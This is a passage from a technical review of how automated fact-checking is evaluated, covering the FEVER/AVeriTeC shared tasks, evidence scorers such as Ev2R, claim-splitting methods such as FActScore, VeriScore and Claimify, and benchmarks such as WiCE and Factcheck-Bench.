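Some of the remaining three quarters comes from disagreement among the raters. Krippendorff's alpha for their verdicts was 0.73, so even an excellent scorer could not match every rating. The rest is scorer error. Such errors partly cancel out when researchers compare systems over hundreds of claims, but they matter more when researchers use a scorer to decide whether the evidence for one claim passes a threshold.

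Most of the improvement on verdicts comes from the classifier, which reached 0.49 without comparing facts. GPT-4o's recall and precision reached 0.31 and 0.28 on their own. This is not surprising, because the classifier predicts verdicts and this part of the test measures whether the evidence leads to the right one.

The correlation also depends on the language model. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash reduced it from 0.50 to 0.13, although the classifier stayed the same. Language models have since improved greatly and may well compare facts more reliably now, but they would still be comparing them with an incomplete set of gold evidence.

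Akhtar and colleagues also tried a scorer that needs no gold evidence. It splits the claim into facts and counts how many of them the retrieved evidence supports or refutes. With GPT-4o, its scores had a correlation of 0.46 with verdict agreement on FEVER, better than Ev2R's 0.37. The correlation was only 0.24 on AVeriTeC and 0.01 on VitaminC. VitaminC's contrasting passages both address the claim, so this scorer would usually give them the same score.

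Another set of tests altered the evidence and measured how far the scores fell. Removing a large part of the evidence cut Ev2R's recall by 59.5% and METEOR by 30.6%. Adding redundant sentences, which should make no difference, left recall almost unchanged but cut METEOR by 26.2%. Ev2R did less well in two other tests. Replacing words with synonyms reduced recall by 11.3%, slightly more than the 8.2% for METEOR. Randomly shuffling the text should have lowered recall substantially but reduced it by only 6.0%.

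### Three competitions, three different tests

The annual FEVER workshop has held three competitions on evidence from the web, which it calls shared tasks. The winning scores were 63% in 2024, 33.17% in 2025 and 54.55% in 2026 (reported as 0.5455). They look like a sharp fall followed by a partial recovery, but the three competitions measured different things:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
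| Test claims | 2,215, text only | 1,000, text only | 352, text with images |
| Evidence scorer | Hungarian METEOR | Ev2R recall | Ev2R recall, with an image check |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Limits on systems | None on models or computing | Open-weight models, one GPU, one minute per claim | None on models or computing |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |
| Baseline score | 11% | 20.23% | 11.36% |
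| Scorer's correlation with human ratings of coverage | 0.005 | 0.404 | 0.310 |

*The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) explains why the organisers changed the rules for 2025. Most of the leading systems in 2024 had relied on commercial language models, which are expensive for newsrooms and make results hard to reproduce. The 2025 systems had to run on a single graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory, without contacting any outside service. The organisers also replaced Hungarian METEOR because its scores had shown almost no relation to human ratings.

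The 2025 scoring used only the recall part of Ev2R. It left out precision for much the same reason as FEVEROUS, to avoid penalising useful evidence that the annotators had not recorded. It also left out the classifier, which gives credit to alternative evidence. The correlation of 0.50 therefore does not apply to the 2025 scores. In a new check with 198 ratings, the correlation was 0.404 for coverage of the gold evidence and 0.244 for relevance to the claim.

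It is hard to say how much each change contributed to the lower scores. The CTU AIC team came third in 2024 with a system based on GPT-4o that scored 50%, and won in 2025 with the much smaller Qwen3-14B. When the organisers ran the winning system with GPT-4o instead, its score fell to 26.90%. They had not adapted the system to GPT-4o, so this is not a fair comparison of the models, but it suggests that the new scorer and new claims, and not only the limits on computing, caused much of the drop from 2024 to 2025.

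The results for claims about numbers also suggest that the scorer mattered. In 2024, systems averaged 29% on these claims, about the same as on other claims. In 2025, they averaged 16% on claims about numbers and 30% on claims about events and properties. The organisers think the change of scorer from METEOR to Ev2R probably contributed. An answer with the wrong figure can share nearly all its words with the gold answer, so METEOR barely penalises it, while Ev2R should treat it as a different fact.

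The 2026 competition used a new dataset, which Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe in *AVerImaTeC*. It contains 1,297 claims that combine text with images, such as a photograph with a false caption. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the scorer to images. If a piece of gold evidence includes an image, a model rates that image's similarity to the system's image from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancels the match.

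This made the scorer less reliable for some systems. The winning team, HUMANE, submitted only text as evidence. Human raters often considered that sufficient, but the gold evidence sometimes included the image from the claim. The correlation between the scorer's results and human ratings of coverage was 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence and 0.310 over all teams, compared with 0.499 between two human raters.

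A system can also raise its score by presenting the same findings more fully. In *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, Ullrich and Drchal (2026) tried three formats on the development set with the system that came third. It scored 31% when it submitted answers alone and 39% when it added the questions and, where relevant, an image. Single statements containing the same kind of information scored 38%.

Most test claims were Refuted (about 64% in 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in 2026), because journalists tend to choose false claims to check. Ullrich and Drchal warn that this imbalance makes accuracy-based scores a poor guide to performance in practice. The 2024 winner scored 73% on Refuted claims, but 19% on those with conflicting or cherry-picked evidence and 12% on NEI claims. In 2025, no system scored above 10% on either of these rarer verdicts.

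*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* also warns that verdict accuracy alone can mislead. On its sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, a small language model that could search the annotators' answers gave the right verdict for 65% of claims, while answering Refuted every time would have scored 66%.

### A prepared copy of the web

Search engines charge for automated use, so the organisers supplied a collection of documents for each claim, and most competitors did not search the live web. In 2024 the collections averaged 955 documents. The organisers built them by searching for the claim, the gold questions and the gold answers, then adding the annotators' sources and some misleading documents on related topics.

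The collection made the search easier because the organisers had used the answers to build it. In a test on 20 claims, searching for the claim alone found complete evidence for six. Adding questions written by a model raised this to nine, and using the annotators' questions raised it to 16. The full set of searches used to build the collection found complete evidence for 19. A system that did well with the collection might do much worse on a claim that nobody had researched.

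The collection also made the task harder, because some documents were missing or unreadable. One team reported that for 297 of 500 development claims, the text of at least one gold document had not been extracted correctly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* examined the collections for 99 claims. Only 39 of these claims had a collection with every page the annotators had cited, and 33 had a collection with none of them. A system could still verify some of these claims with other evidence, but might then fail to match the gold answer.

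Because of an error in the date format, the 2024 collection also wrongly included pages published after some of the claims, including journalists' fact-checks of those claims. The error affected only the last 1,215 test claims, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared scores on these with scores on the first 1,000. The average score was 30% on the affected claims and 27% on the others, and the winner's was 64% and 61%. The teams ranked in roughly the same order on both sets, and the organisers concluded that the error had not greatly affected any group of participants.

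The results suggest that the leak helped somewhat. Among the systems described in papers, the 12 that used the collection scored an average of 5 percentage points higher on the affected claims than on the others. The three that searched Google instead scored slightly lower on the affected claims. Three systems are too few to measure the effect precisely, and the two groups of claims may have differed in other ways. Even if the leak explains the whole difference for the winner, it would have raised the winner's overall score only from 61% to 63%. The organisers have since released a corrected collection.

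### More than one correct answer

One way to give credit for alternative evidence is to record several gold sets and use whichever matches best. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos point out that their formula extends easily to this case, but AVeriTeC has only one set for each claim. *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), a competition on scientific claims about the climate, uses this approach with Ev2R. A claim can have several gold abstracts from research papers. If a system finds an abstract r that the annotators did not label, the scorer compares it with each gold abstract g in the set G and keeps the best result:

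S(r) = max F1(r, g), for g in G

This helps when the new abstract reports the same findings as one of the gold abstracts, but not when it settles the claim with findings that none of them contain.

*TSVer* (2025), a benchmark of claims about data that change over time, uses Ev2R's precision, recall and F1 to compare written explanations of verdicts with gold explanations. An explanation can likewise be correct without giving the same reasons as the gold one.

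Human judgement remains the most direct test. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos suggest reusing their annotation procedure, in which a person sees only the claim and the evidence and decides on a verdict. The person need not know which evidence the original annotators found. As with FEVER, though, someone would have to do this again for every new system.

### The verdict still covers the whole claim

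AVeriTeC's questions divide up the investigation of a claim rather than the claim itself. For example, all three questions about American emissions concern the same statement, that emissions fell. The dataset gives each question an answer and a source, but not a separate verdict.

The original baseline labelled each question-answer pair as supporting the claim, refuting it or irrelevant, then derived the verdict from these labels. If some pairs supported the claim and others refuted it, the verdict was Conflicting Evidence/Cherrypicking. Even with the gold pairs, only about 10% of these verdicts were correct. The baseline often labelled an answer as refuting a true claim when it only added context.

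Ev2R takes its individual facts from the evidence rather than the claim, so a system can find enough of them without checking every part of the claim. Suppose the 2025 scorer were used for the claim about *Red Sundown*, whose gold evidence contains five facts: who wrote the screenplay, who wrote the story and three pen names. A system that found only the sentence listing the pen names would have a recall of 3/5 = 0.6, above the threshold of 0.5. If it answered Supported, it would earn the full point without any evidence of who wrote the film. The same answer would score zero under FEVEROUS's stricter rule.

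## Splitting a claim into parts that can be checked

A reader can split the *Red Sundown* claim into its five parts in a minute or two. A chatbot's answer may contain dozens of such parts, so researchers usually have a language model do the splitting. Most systems follow similar steps:

1. A program divides the text into sentences.
2. A language model lists the sub-claims in each sentence (decomposition).
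3. The model rewrites each sub-claim so that it makes sense without the original text (decontextualisation).
4. The system looks for evidence on each sub-claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it.

*FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a two-sentence example: "Amanda Bauer attended the University of Cincinnati. The school's nickname is Bearcats." Nobody can check the second sentence without knowing which school it means. Decontextualisation replaces "the school" with "the University of Cincinnati". Some systems split the claim and rewrite its parts in a single step.

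### FActScore

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced the form of this procedure that most later work builds on. It was designed to score long texts that mix true and false statements. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

For an answer y, the score is:

f(y) = atomic facts in y that the source supports / all atomic facts in y

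A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula gives every fact the same weight. It also assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because this task comes reasonably close to meeting the assumptions.

In the human study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into facts, and annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then labelled each fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant.

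| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score without irrelevant facts | 49% | 65% | 85% |

The published shares of each label imply that irrelevant facts count against a system. The last row, calculated from those shares, excludes irrelevant facts. In InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's biographies, nearly all the irrelevant facts depended on another fact that was unsupported, so a single error could make two facts count against a system.

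For example, one sentence states that the singer Ylona Garcia appeared in three named television shows. It is split into eight facts. Four are supported: she appeared in various shows, she appeared in *ASAP*, *ASAP* is a show, and its name is short for a longer title. Her appearances in the other two shows are unsupported, so the remaining two facts, that these are shows, are irrelevant. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. With a split that listed only the three appearances, it would score 1/3, or 33%.

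Annotators also changed the size of InstructGPT's facts, splitting them further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%.

All three systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the human labels to test automatic scorers. Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version that used InstructGPT's splits without correcting them. For each system, the best variant came within 2 percentage points of the human score, but no single variant was best for all three. One was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for Perplexity AI.

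### VeriScore

A model can raise its FActScore by including only claims it is likely to get right, since the score doesn't count what an answer leaves out. The method also treats every sentence as checkable, which suits biographies better than advice or fiction. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) addressed both problems.

Their scorer extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" stays a single claim, whereas FActScore's method would probably separate the founding, the year and the place. The model is given up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Evidence comes from Google searches instead of Wikipedia.

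If an answer has n claims and the evidence supports S of them, its score is the F1 of two quantities:

precision = S / n

recall = min(S / K, 1)

K is the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to that type of question. Suppose K is 20. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.45, so it scores 0.60. An answer with 21 supported claims out of 30 has a precision of only 0.70 but a recall of 1, so it scores 0.82. Song and colleagues took this formula from an earlier scorer called SAFE, and they acknowledge that it penalises short answers even when a short answer is enough.

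VeriScore was designed to leave uncheckable content out of its lists of claims. Three annotators compared its lists with SAFE's, which included the claim "3.2 is a number", and chose VeriScore's as having less uncheckable content in 334 of 360 judgements.

Some sentences cannot be split without losing what they assert. An example is the claim that winning a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the win and the reputation without learning whether the win strengthened the reputation. Song and colleagues found that long claims like this often end up without a clear verdict.

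VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported whether search results contradict it or are inconclusive, so a low score does not necessarily mean that an answer is false. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Some claims were inconclusive because splitting the answer had made them too vague, such as one about "a systematic review" that did not identify the review.

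VeriScore remains in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster scorer that uses the same definition of a claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### What makes a good split

Researchers use different names for the properties they want, but their lists largely overlap:

- *Atomicity:* each sub-claim contains one fact.
- *Coverage:* together, the sub-claims include every checkable fact in the text.
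- *Faithfulness:* the sub-claims add nothing to the text.
- *No redundancy:* no sub-claim repeats another.
- *Independence:* a reader can understand each sub-claim alone.

A splitter can easily violate faithfulness by accident. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a sentence predicting that sales will reach 30 million if growth in 2024 is the same as in 2023. A splitter that lists "growth in 2024 is the same as in 2023" as a separate claim presents a condition as something the sentence asserts.

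Atomicity is the most disputed property because splitting has no natural end. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". The obvious split has one sub-claim for each state, but the splitting could continue to "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists". They therefore leave atomicity out of their criteria. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, define the right size as whatever suits the model that will check the sub-claims.

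Automatic ratings of these properties are not very reliable. Mitra and colleagues found that a language model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.56 for redundancy, but only 0.14 for whether a sub-claim had enough context.

### One sentence, six scores

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate good and bad splits with the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Suppose the source describes Babbage as an English mathematician, philosopher and engineer. The table scores their splits, along with the unsplit sentence and a split that repeats itself:

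| Split | Sub-claims about Babbage | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Coarse | French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Fine | Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Incomplete | Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| With additions | Mathematician; philosopher; engineer; dancer; food critic; French | 3 of 6 | 50% |
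| With repetition | A person; mathematician; philosopher; mathematician and philosopher; food critic; French | 4 of 6 | 67% |

The score ranges from 0% to 100%, although the sentence and the source are the same in every row. The coarse split scores 0% because each half contains one error. The split with additions scores the same as the fine one only by chance, because the source supports one of its two invented facts ("engineer") but not the other ("dancer").

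A single verdict for the whole claim depends much less on how the claim is split. Under FEVEROUS's rule, the verdict would be Refuted for every split except the incomplete one, because the source contradicts "French".

### The same biographies, split six ways

Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on 6,000 biographies from the FActScore data, 500 from each of 12 language models. They split each biography with six methods and recalculated the scores. Five methods prompt a language model. The sixth uses a grammatical parser, whose output a language model turns into sentences.

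| Splitting method | Sub-claims per biography | Sub-claims that the original sentence supports | Average FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| A prompt from Chen and others | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| A prompt that includes a grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| The prompt from WiCE, an entailment dataset | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
| Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
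| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

Most of the spread comes from the parser, which, for example, turned a mention of "civil rights" into the sub-claim "Rights are civil". The five prompts differ by only 2.3 points on average. Two of them score 33.0%, although one produces more than twice as many sub-claims as the other, so the average reveals little about how they split claims.

The choice of prompt matters more for individual models. GPT-4 scored between 51.1% and 56.1% depending on the prompt. Even the ranking of models can change with the method. InstructGPT scored slightly higher than Alpaca 65B with the WiCE prompt (43.2% against 42.8%), but Alpaca led by at least 3 points with all the other methods. ChatGPT scored higher than GPT-4 with the parser but lower with every prompt.

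To compare the splits themselves, Wanner and colleagues count how many sub-claims per biography the original sentence supports, a measure they call DecompScore. Their own prompt scored highest, at 42.3, and the WiCE prompt scored lowest, at 20.0. Their prompt includes examples they wrote by hand, which break sentences into properties of one thing and relations between two.

DecompScore penalises omissions, but it also rewards repetition. In the Babbage table, the repetitive split would get 6 and the fine split 4, because the sentence supports every part of both splits.

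Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any sub-claim that the original sentence does not support, so that claims added by the splitter don't count against the model. With their own prompt, this removed 1.2 sub-claims per biography and raised the average FActScore from 33.0% to 35.6%. Part of the rise probably comes from refusals in the data, such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which the splitters had also divided into sub-claims.

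### How much context to add

A sub-claim with too little context can match the wrong evidence. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson which states that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once a splitter isolates that statement from the rest of the text, a record of another Ann Jansson's medal appears to support it.

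Adding "the Swedish footballer" resolves the ambiguity. Adding her date of birth and club as well would make the sub-claim harder to verify, because few documents about her mention all of these details. Gunjal and Durrett use the term "molecular fact" for a sub-claim with just enough context to be unambiguous. Among unambiguous rewrites, they prefer the one that the most documents would support.

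The researchers tested for excess context with 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. One rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" also described the album as a compilation. The researchers generated articles that confirmed the original fact but not the added one, then checked by hand whether the addition had been necessary. Unnecessary additions changed the label from supported to unsupported for 1.7% of all claims with SAFE's rewriting prompt, and for 9.6% with a simpler one. Even these small shares could mean several wrong labels in a biography, which can contain dozens of facts.

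A second test used 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. To count as correct, a checker had to agree with the human label and rely on evidence about the right person. Gunjal and Durrett also judged 25 rewrites from each method by hand:

| Version of the claim | Average words | Accuracy | Just enough context | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic fact, not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7% | – | – |
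| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 24% | 76% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 52% | 24% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 16% | 28% |

All three kinds of rewriting helped. The simple prompt was the most accurate, but 56% of its rewrites included unnecessary information. The percentages in the last two columns are rough because they are based on only 25 examples per method.

The molecular method also relies on GPT-4's internal knowledge of which people share a name. Metropolitansky and Larson object that using a model's internal knowledge can introduce errors that were not in the text.

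### Claimify

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if it would change the result of the check. In their example, John Smith defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles. The sub-claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and reject the sub-claim.

To detect such cases, they write a second version of each sub-claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on each version separately and compare the verdicts. They also look for correct verdicts based on the wrong evidence. For example, an article about someone who designs buildings might be taken as support for "Miller has been described as an architect", when the text was about Stephen Miller, the architect of an immigration policy.

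The claim splitter Claimify first removes uncheckable content, then resolves ambiguity and finally splits what remains. One example sentence says that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text doesn't show which is meant, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear.

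Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four splitters on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Three of these were VeriScore, SAFE and the method from *DnDScore* (2024), which splits and decontextualises claims together. To measure coverage, they divided each sentence into elements and recorded which ones could be checked. For example, in a sentence about the "iconic" American flag with its 50 stars and 13 stripes, the numbers can be checked but "iconic" can't.

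| Method | Sub-claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements included | Included elements that are checkable | Sub-claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 96.7% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 98.6% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 81.7% | 78.2% |
| DnDScore | 89.1% | 92.2% | 81.2% | 78.4% |

*The last column uses evidence from Google searches.*

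VeriScore rarely included anything uncheckable, but it missed 44% of the checkable content, so errors there could not lower a model's score. DnDScore missed the least, but about one in nine of its sub-claims did not follow from the text. Claimify had the best balance, though its advantage on context was only about 2 points. GPT-4o both split the text and judged the results, but the researchers agreed with most of its judgements in samples of 80.

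Claimify discards sentences that are too ambiguous, so they don't affect the percentage of supported claims. A vaguely worded answer could therefore score as well as a precise one, and readers wouldn't see the difference unless the evaluator also reported how much text was discarded.

### Repetition and partial credit

FActScore's prompt still produces repetitive sub-claims when a newer model runs it. Magomere and colleagues ran it with Llama-3.1-8B and got an average of 22.9 sub-claims per text, compared with 8.3 from VeriScore's prompt. Three annotators then rated splits of 25 answers without knowing which method had produced each split. FActScore's splits were about as complete as the best of the others, but almost all of them contained overlapping sub-claims. They also included trivial statements such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

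Magomere and colleagues also trained a splitter by rewarding it when the checking model reached the right verdict. With only this reward and one for correct formatting, the splitter learned to divide sentences less, producing 1.49 sub-claims per sentence instead of 2.00 in one test. They had to add a reward for split quality to prevent this. A split that helps a checker reach a verdict may therefore be too coarse to show where an error lies. Whether splitting improves verdicts depends partly on the evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found a clear gain only when each sub-claim came with its own evidence.

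*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) separates a core fact from its qualifiers, to keep context without losing detail. In a sentence about France in 2026, the core fact is that the country has a population of 64.5 million, and the qualifiers are the year and the exclusion of overseas departments. The checker receives all three together but can mark each one wrong separately. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3, whereas VeriScore, which keeps it whole, would give it 0. Partial credit may be too generous here, since a population figure with the wrong year can mislead as much as a wrong figure.

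TriQua also counts repeated parts only once. For example, a sentence might say that Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. If the splitter attaches the club to each trophy, it produces four parts, two of them identical. If the club is wrong and both trophies are right, counting the repeated part twice gives a score of 2/4, and counting it once gives 2/3.

On 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for VeriScore. Both used Qwen3.5-397B, a 2026 model. The human scores depend on how annotators and InstructGPT divided the text in 2023, so closer agreement partly reflects a more similar way of dividing text into facts.

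*The Warrant Gap* (2026) reports that splitting every claim by a fixed template of six slots, such as who, what and when, breaks short claims into fragments too vague to check. Letting the number of sub-claims vary avoids this.

Recent models can split simple material into sub-claims very well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the paper's authors checked 410 sub-claims from 15 answers. All but one were faithful to the answer, 96.8% made sense alone, and only three claims from the answers were missing. The sample was small and consisted of biographies and answers on science and geography. They did not check for repetition or whether each sub-claim contained only one fact.

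### Questions instead of statements

The main alternative is to split a claim into questions. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, which introduced the ClaimDecomp dataset, distinguishes literal questions, about what the claim states, from implied ones, about what it suggests. For the claim that the USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions, a literal question would be whether emissions fell, and an implied one might be whether they have continued to fall.

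The questions a claim implies can show that it is accurate but misleading, which a list of sub-claims cannot do. A question also leaves the answer open, so a search based on it can find the correct figure rather than pages that repeat the claim's figure.

The useful questions are also the hardest to generate. The best model that saw only the claim and its context produced more than 70% of the literal questions that annotators had written but only 18% of the implied ones, even though the researchers told it how many questions to write. Most of the implied questions it produced drew on knowledge of the subject. A model that also saw a fact-checker's written justification produced about half of the implied questions, but nobody has such a justification for a new claim. These results are from 2022, and current models would probably do better.

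Turning a claim into questions also adds a step where a checker can go wrong. Min and colleagues turned each atomic fact into a question, answered it from Wikipedia and compared the answer with the fact. For InstructGPT's biographies, this method had an F1 of 65.3%, compared with 78.9% when they asked whether the fact was true or false. For Perplexity AI's, the figures were 47.3% and 69.2%. They attributed the lower scores to a lack of control over which questions the model generated. A question about the wrong detail can be answered correctly and still leave the fact unchecked.

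## Benchmarks that label sub-claims and their evidence

Several benchmarks label the parts of a claim separately. Min and colleagues had people label thousands of atomic facts for FActScore, and some later datasets also record the evidence for each part. The benchmarks differ in who split the claims, who labelled the parts and how much searching a system has to do. Of the main datasets, only one combines human labels, evidence for each sub-claim and a search of the open web. It covers just 94 ChatGPT answers and does not score the evidence a system finds.

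### Wikipedia sentences and their sources

*WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) collects 1,967 sentences from Wikipedia and the web articles they cite. When a sentence goes beyond its source, it is because a Wikipedia editor wrote it that way or cited an unsuitable page, not because someone altered the claim to make it false.

GPT-3.5 split each sentence into two to six sub-claims, for a total of 5,377. Crowd workers read the cited article and labelled each sub-claim Supported, Partially Supported or Not Supported. They also selected the sentences that support it and highlighted any words that the article does not support. Five workers labelled each claim in the development and test sets, and three labelled each claim in the training set.

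One claim states that Canada selected Richard Amardi on 22 August 2017 for its men's basketball team, to play in a tournament in Argentina. Sentence 41 of the cited article gives that date for the team's announcement, and the list at sentence 77 includes Amardi. Together, the two sentences support the claim. If the article had given no date, the right label would have been Partially Supported, and workers would have highlighted the date.

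Workers also checked the splits of about 700 claims. The sub-claims covered the whole sentence in 92.3% of cases, and 97.7% of individual sub-claims were faithful to their sentence. Some errors came from splitting too far. For example, GPT-3.5 put Elisabeth Murdoch's founding of a production company and her resignation as a broadcaster in separate sub-claims, which left out that she resigned first. Kamoi and colleagues corrected such errors by hand in the development and test sets, but not in the training set.

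The label for a whole claim follows from its parts. If all the sub-claims are Supported, so is the claim, and if all are Not Supported, the claim is too. Any other mixture makes it Partially Supported. On the development set, the labels were:

| | Supported | Partially Supported | Not Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claims | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Sub-claims | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

More than half of the claims are therefore only partly supported. Most of these would get the verdict NEI in FEVEROUS, although their sources confirm much of what they state. These shares do not measure how reliable Wikipedia's citations are in general, because Kamoi and colleagues selected for difficult cases. In the last filtering step for the development set, they dropped 45% of the remaining claims because a model had judged every part supported.

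WiCE also has no label for contradiction. Its Not Supported label covers both sub-claims that the article contradicts and those it never mentions. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims are true. The dataset can therefore test whether a system detects missing support, but not whether it can refute a claim.

In one experiment, models received the supporting sentences and had to decide whether a claim was fully supported. The table gives their F1 scores:

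| | Whole claims | Sub-claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 39.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4 | 61.0% | 91.1% |
| T5-3B, trained on WiCE | 77.8% | 88.7% |
| People | 83.3% | 94.4% |

GPT-4 scored within about 3 points of people on sub-claims but 22 points below them on whole claims. Scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because a larger share of sub-claims are Supported, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. The samples were small (100 claims and 100 sub-claims for the models, 50 claims for people), and newer models would probably do better.

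Finding the supporting sentences was harder than judging them. The articles average about 120 sentences. The best model selected the supporting ones with an F1 of 67.4% for whole claims and 58.6% for sub-claims, while people scored above 90% on both.

Kamoi and colleagues also tested whether splitting a claim helps a model judge it. The model gave each sub-claim a probability of being supported, and the researchers combined the probabilities with a harmonic mean:

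score = n / (1/p₁ + … + 1/pₙ)

If three sub-claims have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score is 0.54. The ordinary average would be 0.70, which gives too little weight to the weak sub-claim. Taking the lowest value would give 0.30, but then one mistaken probability can determine the score, and Kamoi and colleagues found this rule sensitive to errors.

Splitting claims and combining the sub-claim scores with the harmonic mean raised a T5-3B model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a supported claim above an unsupported one, from 82.0% to 88.0%. For a version with extra training on another entailment dataset, AUROC rose only from 88.2% to 89.7%, so splitting may help weaker models more.

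### ChatGPT's answers, checked step by step

A wrong verdict from a fact-checking system does not show which step failed. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) therefore records the right output for every step. Annotators split ChatGPT's answers into sub-claims, added missing context and decided which sub-claims were worth checking. They then judged the evidence, decided whether each sub-claim was true, corrected the false ones and rewrote the answers.

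The benchmark contains 94 answers, 311 sentences and 678 sub-claims, 661 of them worth checking. Each of these 661 has five web passages, which annotators marked as supporting it, partially supporting it, refuting it or irrelevant. The final labels are true, false and not enough evidence. These labels also show which sentences and answers contain errors, so a system can be scored on sub-claims, sentences and answers.

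One answer states that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and "as such" has no king. An annotator could check this as one statement or split it into separate claims about the monarchy and the king. Another sentence calls Elizabeth II the queen of 15 "other" Commonwealth realms. Read alone, that sub-claim leaves out Canada, so it must be reworded as either 16 realms including Canada or 15 realms besides Canada.

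ChatGPT and the annotators produced the same number of sub-claims for 211 of the 277 sentences with something to check. ChatGPT produced more for 48 sentences and fewer for 18. But the annotators had started from ChatGPT's splits, which probably increased the agreement.

The models did worse on the other steps. ChatGPT wrongly classed 46 of those 277 sentences as having nothing to check, so a system that relied on it would have missed any errors in them. ChatGPT's macro-F1 was only 0.33 when it chose among the four evidence labels. A smaller model, LLaMA 2, almost never chose partial support.

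Wang and colleagues also measured how well whole systems detect false sub-claims:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling everything false | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 with web pages | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity.ai | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 with Google search | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The best system found four-fifths of the errors, but nearly half of its warnings were wrong. The models tested are several generations old, and the benchmark is too small to separate systems with similar results. With 159 false sub-claims, a recall of 0.80 has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points.

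Annotators could reach a decision from the five passages for 439 sub-claims and had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222. More than half of the passages were irrelevant. Evidence on false sub-claims was especially hard to find. Annotators searched by hand for evidence on 76 of the 159 false sub-claims (48%), compared with 125 of the 472 true ones (26%). They never found enough evidence for 30 sub-claims.

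The error rate is a poor guide to ChatGPT's accuracy in general, because Wang and colleagues looked for answers that were likely to be wrong. They started with mistakes that users had posted online and questions of their own, then added answers in which an automatic check had found support for fewer than 20% of the facts.

### Sub-claims without human verdicts

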